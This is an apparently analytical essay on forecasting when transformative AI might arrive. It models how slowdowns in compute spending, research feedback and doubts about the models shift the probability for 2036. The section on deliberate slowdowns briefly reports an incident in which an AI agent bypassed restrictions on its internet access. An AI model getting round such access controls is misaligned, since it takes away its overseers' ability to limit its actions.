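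The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the horizons are estimated from benchmark scores, and METR measured the Llama horizons less carefully than usual. The remaining levelling off may also be real. Allowing γ to fall as compute rises improved the fit to 97.2% and increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

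A more serious limitation is that the test provides no evidence about E. It shows that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, but the prediction also requires improvements in methods to depend on computing power. When the model includes human researchers, halving computing growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour makes little difference. Automated labour could make a much larger difference, and the team says the model stops applying if AI research accelerates without more computing power.

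Recent data also fit the rule less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion to run models for customers. That leaves about $4 billion for research. In late 2025, OpenAI expected to spend just over $9 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder. With better chips, that means roughly three times the computing power of 2024, which is slightly slower growth than before. The rule therefore predicts a doubling time of seven or eight months for 2025, but horizons were doubling about every four. Something besides computing power, perhaps the shift to reinforcement learning, must have contributed.

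### OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections. In those projections, computing power stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. The team assumes that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven years. The 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two doublings, so it would have reached a month in 2030 or 2031 on the old trend, and would reach it in 2037 or 2038 with the slowdown. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

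OpenAI has since raised its spending plans several times. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, although Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure may cover more kinds of spending.

Computing growth still slows under OpenAI's larger spending totals. OpenAI's projections from early 2026 put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A news report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* gives $121 billion for research computing in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less than $100 billion in 2030 (the quotation has "million", presumably by mistake). With the 2026 and 2027 figures, these add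 up to roughly $440 billion, which suggests they come from the same plan. If chips improve by 35% a year, OpenAI's research computing would grow about 2.5-fold in 2028, 1.4-fold in 2029 and hardly at all in 2030.

A larger budget helps by raising the level of computing power at which growth slows. If OpenAI reached twice as much computing power before its spending leveled off, every later milestone would come about two years earlier under the rule, because better chips alone would need a little over two years to provide the same doubling. The one-month horizon at 50% success, for example, would move from 2033 to about 2031.

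New horizon measurements matter more than the new budgets. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours in April 2026 is well above the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. From there, a working month is 3.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach it in about two years, in 2028, before the slowdown. If horizon growth fell to a quarter of its old rate at the end of 2028, reaching a month at 80% success would take until mid-2031. The seven-year delay shrinks to two years because agents are closer to a one-month horizon when growth slows.

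OpenAI's projections for the late 2020s may also be a poor guide to actual spending. In early 2025 the company expected to burn $11 billion of cash in 2028. It raised that figure to $47 billion in the autumn and $85 billion in early 2026, yet all three forecasts showed it earning about $40 billion in 2030. A plan that has to end in profit will show spending growth slowing by then, regardless of what the company eventually does.

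Spending could also fall short of the plan. The investment firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Cancelled or delayed data centres would lower that spending. OpenAI is on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

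### The slowdowns already in the models

Most of the forecasting models already include some slowdown, so subtracting a separate allowance for one would partly count it twice.

| Model | What slows computing growth |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Spending on a single run can't exceed a set share of world output |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and John's rerun | The largest run can use at most 10% of the world's AI chips |
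| John's conservative scenario | Growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year |
| GATE | Computing power costs more the faster the world expands it |
| AI Futures Model and Kwa's model | Growth declines gradually after 2029 |
| METR's task-horizon trend | Nothing, unless the forecaster lengthens the doubling time |

In the Direct Approach, computing growth slows around 2030. At the central growth rate, the largest training run would cost about $120 billion in 2030 and would pass the median spending limit of roughly $190 billion the following year. After that, computing power grows only through better chips and a growing world economy.

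Under Davidson's cap, by contrast, the largest training run can keep growing after it reaches 10% of the world's chips, but only as fast as the total stock of chips grows. Higher spending across the industry can sustain that growth, and research feedback in the model encourages such spending.

GATE assumes that rapid expansion is expensive but leaves out the years spent waiting for one project to finish before the next can begin. Epoch AI says that accounting for these long lead times would moderate GATE's economic predictions.

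In his note for METR, Kwa assumes a much milder slowdown than the banks' forecasts imply. He assumes that computing power doubles in 2030 and that its annual growth then falls linearly, to 1.8-fold in 2036 and 1.25-fold in 2058. He chose this path to approximate the one in the AI Futures Model, so both models would give later dates if spending levelled off in 2028.

### How research feedback softens the effect

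In a model with strong feedback, AI often reaches the milestone before computing growth slows. If AI automates research in 2028, a slowdown in 2030 can't delay that milestone. Feedback also makes up for some of the missing growth, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

The estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, with labour at two-thirds of the weight in research and λ/β at 0.95, give an idea of how large this substitute could be. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the supply of labour grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows at a rate g, then

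growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33g + 0.67 × (g + growth of A))

which gives growth of A = 2.6g, compared with 0.95g when experiments are the only input. Computing growth of 1.7-fold a year would then increase effective compute as fast as 2.7-fold growth does when experiments are the only input.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats AI researchers as perfect replacements for people and gives labour a large weight. Kwa's model gives labour far less weight, so feedback offsets much less of a slowdown. In his fastest runs, automated coders also multiply faster than chips, leaving each coder with far less computing power for experiments than coders have today.

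### Deliberate slowdowns

A shortage of money or electricity slows the growth of computing power but leaves existing chips running, whereas a deliberate pause can stop training while chips and money are still available. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

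A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast for 2036. If all progress stopped for three years, a forecaster's probability for 2036 would fall to the one they now give for 2033. This would lower Lifland's August forecast of an Automated Coder from about 70% to 65%. Most of the runs that meet the deadline do so several years early, and chips that companies buy during a pause would help them catch up afterwards.

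Limits on computing power that last for years would slow progress much more. One simulation, based on a modified version of the AI Futures Model, cut a company's research computing to a tenth and kept it there. Progress was about six times slower than with computing power frozen at its original level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, the six years from the end of 2030 to the end of 2036 would bring about as much progress as one year with computing power frozen.

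Financial and deliberate slowdowns can also cause each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. That decision delays a large source of money for chips. Key4biz interprets the American midterm elections as a vote for stricter regulation of data centres. In a forecasting model, a local ban on construction would have the same effect as an electricity shortage, even though the ban would be a political decision.

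### How early and how deep

The table below assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold until the slowdown begins. "Half" means that physical compute then gains half as many orders of magnitude a year, so fourfold growth becomes twofold. "A quarter" means 1.4-fold growth, about what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat. The table also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and its ranges use Kwa's values of 0.3 to 1 for β. The last column applies the proportional rule to a task horizon that doubles every seven months before the slowdown.

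| Slowdown begins | Growth of computing power afterwards | Effective compute gained, 2027–2036 (orders of magnitude) | Horizon doublings, April 2026 to end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Unchanged | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| End of 2028 | Half | 6.8–7.3 | 11.4 |
| End of 2028 | A quarter | 4.9–5.6 | 8.0 |
| End of 2028 | None | 3.1–4.0 | 4.6 |
| End of 2030 | Half | 7.8–8.3 | 13.1 |
| End of 2030 | A quarter | 6.5–7.1 | 10.6 |
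| End of 2030 | None | 5.2–5.9 | 8.0 |
| End of 2032 | Half | 8.9–9.2 | 14.9 |
| End of 2032 | A quarter | 8.0–8.4 | 13.1 |
| End of 2032 | None | 7.2–7.7 | 11.4 |

John's training requirement is about three orders of magnitude above the effective compute of late 2026. Effective compute can still reach it by the end of 2036 under every slowdown in the table, though a complete stop at the end of 2028 leaves almost no margin. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is about seven orders of magnitude above the late-2026 level. Reaching it by the end of 2036 would be in doubt only if computing growth halved by the end of 2028 or fell to a quarter of its rate by the end of 2030. A slowdown that begins at the end of 2032 would come too late to affect whether either requirement is met by the end of 2036.

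Time horizons lead to a similar conclusion if a horizon of one work-year is enough for transformative AI. Reaching that horizon at 50% success takes seven doublings, and only a complete stop at the end of 2028 prevents it. A horizon of 125 work-years takes 14 doublings, which only the latest and mildest slowdown in the table allows by the end of 2036. But if horizons keep doubling every four months until the end of 2030, even a fall to a quarter of that rate allows more than 18 doublings.

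A slowdown around 2030 also has a fairly small effect on the forecast from Kwa's model. In a rough reconstruction with his other inputs at their middle values, AI reaches 99% automation of research in early 2033. If computing power grows only 1.35-fold a year from the start of 2030, the date moves to spring 2035, since AI has by then covered nearly two-thirds of the distance to 99% automation, measured in orders of magnitude. If the same slowdown starts a year earlier, the date moves to mid-2036, only a few months before the deadline. If computing power stops growing in 2030, AI can do about 98% of research at the end of 2036, and the last percentage point takes many more years.

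## Which settings bring the 2036 probability below ten percent

In each model, a slow enough setting for some input moves the date past 2036. Getting the probability below ten percent is much harder, because more than 90 percent of the weight must be on settings that give dates after 2036. The table lists each model's result and a change that would move its date, or median date, past 2036. An asterisk marks a probability that assumes the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026.

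| Model | Milestone | Result for 2036 | Kind of result | What would put the date past 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, current defaults | Enough compute for transformative AI | About 70%* | Distribution | AI must pass as human over 222,000 tokens |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | Enough compute for transformative AI | About 20% | Distribution | Already past (median 2065) |
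| Full Takeoff Model | All cognitive tasks | 29%* | Distribution | Already past (median 2043) |
| Full Takeoff Model, aggressive version | All cognitive tasks | 55%* | Distribution | Median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10³¹ |
| John's rerun | All cognitive tasks | Late 2028; probability unknown | Single run | Undoing both of his changes (2040) |
| GATE | All tasks, including physical ones | Between 2034 and 2040; probability unknown | Single run | Investment stays near 0.2% of world output |
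| METR's trend | Tasks of one work-year at 50% success | 2030; probability unknown | Trend line | Doublings slower than every 18 months |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's 2025 inputs | Automated Coder | 70% | Distribution | Steady ten-month doublings of the horizon |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's 2025 inputs | Better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Just over 50% | Distribution | Almost any delay (median mid-2036) |
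| AI Futures Model, filtered in November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027; probability unknown | Distribution | Unknown |
| Kwa's model | 99% automation of AI research | About 95% | Distribution | The slowest automation in his range (2038) |

Most of these percentages are interpolations or rough reconstructions, and they range from about 20% to about 95%. They refer to different events, so an average of them, such as 62% for Kwa's 95% and Davidson's 29%, would not be a meaningful probability.

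METR's trend is the hardest to compare with the others because task length doesn't measure AI's effect on the world. Megan Kinniment of METR expects AI to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by early 2030. According to *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (張, 2025), she thinks such AI might disrupt the economy less than people imagine but would be enough to speed up AI research.

### How likely a slowdown would have to be

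Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2036 if computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and a 5% chance if growth slows. If w is the probability of a slowdown, the total is

0.70 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w

If the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 70% without a slowdown and 5% with one, a 50% chance of a slowdown gives an overall probability of 37.5%, and an 80% chance gives 18%. The overall probability falls below ten percent only if the chance of a slowdown exceeds about 92% (0.60/0.65).

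Someone who starts from Davidson's 29% and keeps the same 5% for the slow case can give a slowdown a lower probability, 79%, and still get down to ten percent. But if the slow case gives ten percent or more, as many slow settings do, no probability of a slowdown will bring the overall figure below ten percent. In a simplified version of the Direct Approach, for example, transformative AI still has about a one in three chance of arriving by 2036 if algorithms stopped improving in 2023.

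Hadshar's exercise with the tournament forecasts is the closest published attempt to get a low probability from one of these models, and it still implies roughly 20% for 2036. The forecasters themselves gave much lower estimates, but those did not come from the model.

### Combining slow settings

One slow input is seldom enough to bring the probability below ten percent, so a sceptic might combine a high training requirement, slow algorithms, weak research feedback and an early slowdown in computing growth. The next table combines them in a simple calculation. Every row has weak feedback because the calculation assumes that AI's help with research never speeds up progress beyond the stated rates. Unless otherwise noted, computing power grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year. After computing growth slows, algorithms also improve more slowly because researchers have less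 computing power for experiments.

| Setting | Effective compute gained, 2027–2036 (orders of magnitude) | Reaches 2 × 10³² FLOP (about 3 away)? | Reaches 10³⁶ (about 7 away)? | Reaches 10³⁹ (about 10 away)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 10.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 7.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing growth halves at the end of 2028 | 6.8–7.3 | Yes | Borderline | No |
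| Both | 4.9–5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Slow algorithms, and computing growth falls to a quarter | 3.5–3.8 | Yes | No | No |

The compute requirement matters most here. John's 2 × 10³² is within reach in every row, while Davidson's 10³⁶ is out of reach if algorithmic progress is slow and compute growth halves. To get below ten percent this way, a forecaster would need to be more than 90% confident that the requirement is near 10³⁶ or higher and that growth will be too slow to reach it. Such a high requirement is hard to defend now that AI appears to be speeding up research at compute levels where Davidson's default thresholds predict no automation. A requirement of 10³⁶ could still be right if the hardest tasks need vastly more compute than the easiest, but no one has good enough evidence to be that confident in it.

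Weak feedback has also been harder to assume since METR's November report on Anthropic, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. In a statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

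METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. The feedback could therefore still fade if the research that remains is the kind AI does badly. Even removing the feedback from Kwa's model, however, lowers its 2036 probability only from about 95% to about 90%.

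### When slow settings come together

The chance of several slow settings at once depends on whether they share causes. If slow algorithmic progress and an early slowdown in computing growth each have a 25% chance and are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. But if a slowdown would leave researchers so short of computing power for experiments that slow algorithmic progress became 70% likely, the chance of both rises to 17.5%.

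The inputs may also be linked in other ways. If the hardest tasks need far more compute than investors expect, AI may disappoint its customers, who would then spend less, and companies would buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers. Less capable AI would also give researchers less help. But a shortage of one input can also lead to improvements in another, because a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to improve its algorithms.

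The AI Futures Model already includes one such link, between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at choosing experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, 17% of all its simulations had a takeoff at least as fast as the one in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The link also makes slow progress in coding more likely to coincide with slow progress in choosing experiments.

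Kwa's note for METR draws the model's inputs independently. In a rough reconstruction of the model, about 95% of runs meet the 2036 deadline when the speed of automation and the rate at which ideas get harder to find vary independently. If the two were perfectly correlated, about 87% would still meet it.

Correlation can't raise the chance of a combination above the chance of its least likely part. In Epoch AI's model, the sharp-judge setting has a 15% chance and the long-text setting has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1.5%, and the strongest possible correlation would raise it to 10%. A forecaster who gives a combination a 90% chance must therefore give every part at least 90%.

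Correlation also makes it more likely that none of the slow settings occurs. In the example of slow algorithms and a slowdown in computing, linking the two lowers the chance of at least one from 44% to 32.5%. Independence would therefore help a sceptic's case if any one slow setting were enough to delay the milestone past 2036. With four independent settings, each would need only a 44% chance for at least one to be 90% likely. In most of the models, however, a single slow setting can't delay the milestone that long.

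### Checking the models against events

A proper backtest would give a model only data from before some date and compare its forecast with what followed. Kwa considered one and judged it infeasible, because his model mainly describes automated AI research and AI did almost none of that research before 2025. The feedback loops in Davidson's model and GATE have the same problem, though anyone can check the models' assumptions about spending and algorithms.

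The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the project's story *AI 2027* was much too optimistic about the software test SWE-bench Verified. In the story, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. METR's 80% time horizons, by contrast, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central trajectory.

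The project first estimated real progress across all its measures at about 65% of the story's pace, and later at about 75%. If real progress also runs at 75% of the pace the models predict, the ten years to the end of 2036 will bring the progress they predict by mid-2034. That would lower the probability of an Automated Coder in Lifland's August forecast from about 70% to a little over 65%. However, the comparison does not test whether the models' thresholds are correct.

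Coding mistakes can shift a model's forecast as much as mistaken assumptions about the world. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting the faults that critics had found in one version moved its median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. An error of that size badly distorts a forecast for 2027 but has much less effect on one for 2036.

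In 2026 the errors were in the other direction. The AI Futures Model had all but ruled out the acceleration that METR reported in November. Kwa's February inputs also look too cautious. They assumed that AI multiplied researchers' output by at most two in January, and with middle values his model does not reach a factor of 2.5 until around the start of 2027. By July, Kwa had estimated from Anthropic's coding figures that AI had multiplied the output of the company's researchers by about 2.5 in the second quarter. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

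The older forecasts that compared computers with the brain have the longest track record. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with other predictions at the time. But Moravec's 2010 date is the only one that has passed, and it was wrong.

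### How little trust would be enough

Besides changing the inputs, a sceptic can doubt that the equations describe the world at all. Suppose a model gives 70% and the sceptic assigns zero probability if the model is wrong. The total is then 70% multiplied by the sceptic's trust in the model, and it falls below ten percent when that trust is under about 14%. The trust threshold is 34% for Davidson's 29% and about 11% for Kwa's 95%.

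Zero is an extreme alternative, though, because finding a fault in a model removes a reason to expect the milestone by 2036 but gives no reason to rule it out. A sceptic who would still assign 5% without the model must put a weight of less than 8% on its 70% forecast for the average to fall below 10%. If the sceptic would assign 10% without the model, no weighting of the two brings the average below 10%.

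### The case for very low trust

The models are not fully independent. Davidson's model and GATE take their training requirements from the method of Cotra's biological anchors, and John used Davidson's simulation for his rerun. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model, which depends partly on METR's time horizons. All of the simulations assume that enough effective compute will produce the milestone. If five models each had a 50% chance of depending on a false assumption, all five would be wrong about 3% of the time if their assumptions were unrelated, but half the time if they shared one assumption, even if their dates agreed.

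Nobody has been able to test the thresholds either, because no AI has clearly reached these milestones. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change was reasonable, but an estimate that can fall by two-thirds because of an impression should have a very wide range.

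The thresholds may also change as automation proceeds. Davidson defines full automation by the tasks that people already do, but automation may create new tasks that AI can't do. He suggests that users add those tasks to the training requirement and assume that AI labour is a poorer substitute for scarce human labour. A critic replied that the requirement would then depend on the date, since a slower transition leaves more time for new tasks to appear. Users would therefore need to forecast the course of automation, which the model is meant to predict, in order to set the requirement.

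AI models can do well on tests and still be of little use in jobs. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models could beat people on a test of reading comprehension but were useless for most tasks. METR's second trial with software developers found that AI reduced the time tasks took by only 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. The trial probably understates the gains, but neither result ruled out no effect.

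Time horizons vary so much with the kind of software work and how it is judged that one trend line is weak evidence about law, management or medicine. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site describes a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight when judged by the maintainers' standard. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four.

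Current AI may also lack abilities that more compute won't provide. Kokotajlo considers two such gaps especially plausible: continual learning, which is the ability to keep acquiring skills on the job as an employee does, and learning from as few examples as people need. He believes there has been progress on both but wouldn't be very surprised if it covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. If either needs an invention that nobody has made, the growth of computing power is a poor guide to when it will come, and the models' dates could all be too early for the same reason.

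### Why trust that low is hard to justify

These objections support wide uncertainty more than a trust of 14% and a fallback of zero. Many of the gaps between tests and jobs are too small to matter over ten years. A fall from 50 minutes to eight is 2.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at seven months per doubling. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third of those on METR's suite. That is less than a year's delay, and the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Naam's much larger estimates for OpenAI and Google would mean a delay of about three years. AI would miss the milestone for a decade only if the gap kept widening or the required horizon were very long.

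The missing abilities are a more serious problem, but AI may not need them to speed up research. Kokotajlo suggests that companies could partly replace continual learning by regularly updating their models with what thousands of deployed agents have learned. He expects faster research to bring the missing inventions sooner. He also points out that deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, an ability that many people expected to come late. Those tests covered only problems with verifiable answers, so they don't show whether AI can match experts at the hardest kind of judgement.

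Some evidence also comes from outside the compute models. In December 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. The AI Futures Project calculates that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to total world output, around the end of 2031. The project admits that the method is a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. Even reaching $100 trillion by the end of 2036 would require revenue to grow 2.2-fold every year. The extrapolation is some evidence against a probability near zero, but it isn't worth much as a forecast.

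The published criticism doesn't give a low probability either. The critic of Davidson's automation formula concluded that the model gave little reason to change one's mind in either direction. The physicist who examined the *AI 2027* model declined to build a replacement. Both criticisms are reasons to keep the estimate one had before seeing the models, so someone who started at 15% should stay at about 15%.

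A forecaster can get below ten percent more easily with two moderate doubts than with one extreme doubt. Suppose her model gives a 70% probability that AI will automate AI research by 2036, but she thinks the model has only a 50% chance of being right and assigns zero probability if it is wrong. That leaves 35%. If she also thinks there is only a 25% chance that automated research would lead to transformative AI by 2036, the result is just under 9%. If she raised that chance to 50%, the result would be 17.5%.

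Whether the second doubt is reasonable depends on the definition of transformative AI. If AI has to have changed the world by 2036, slow adoption, regulation and a shortage of factories could easily justify one in four. If it only has to be capable of changing the world once people deploy it widely, those obstacles don't count, and she would have to believe that AI could do nearly all AI research but would probably remain unable, for years, to do most other important work.
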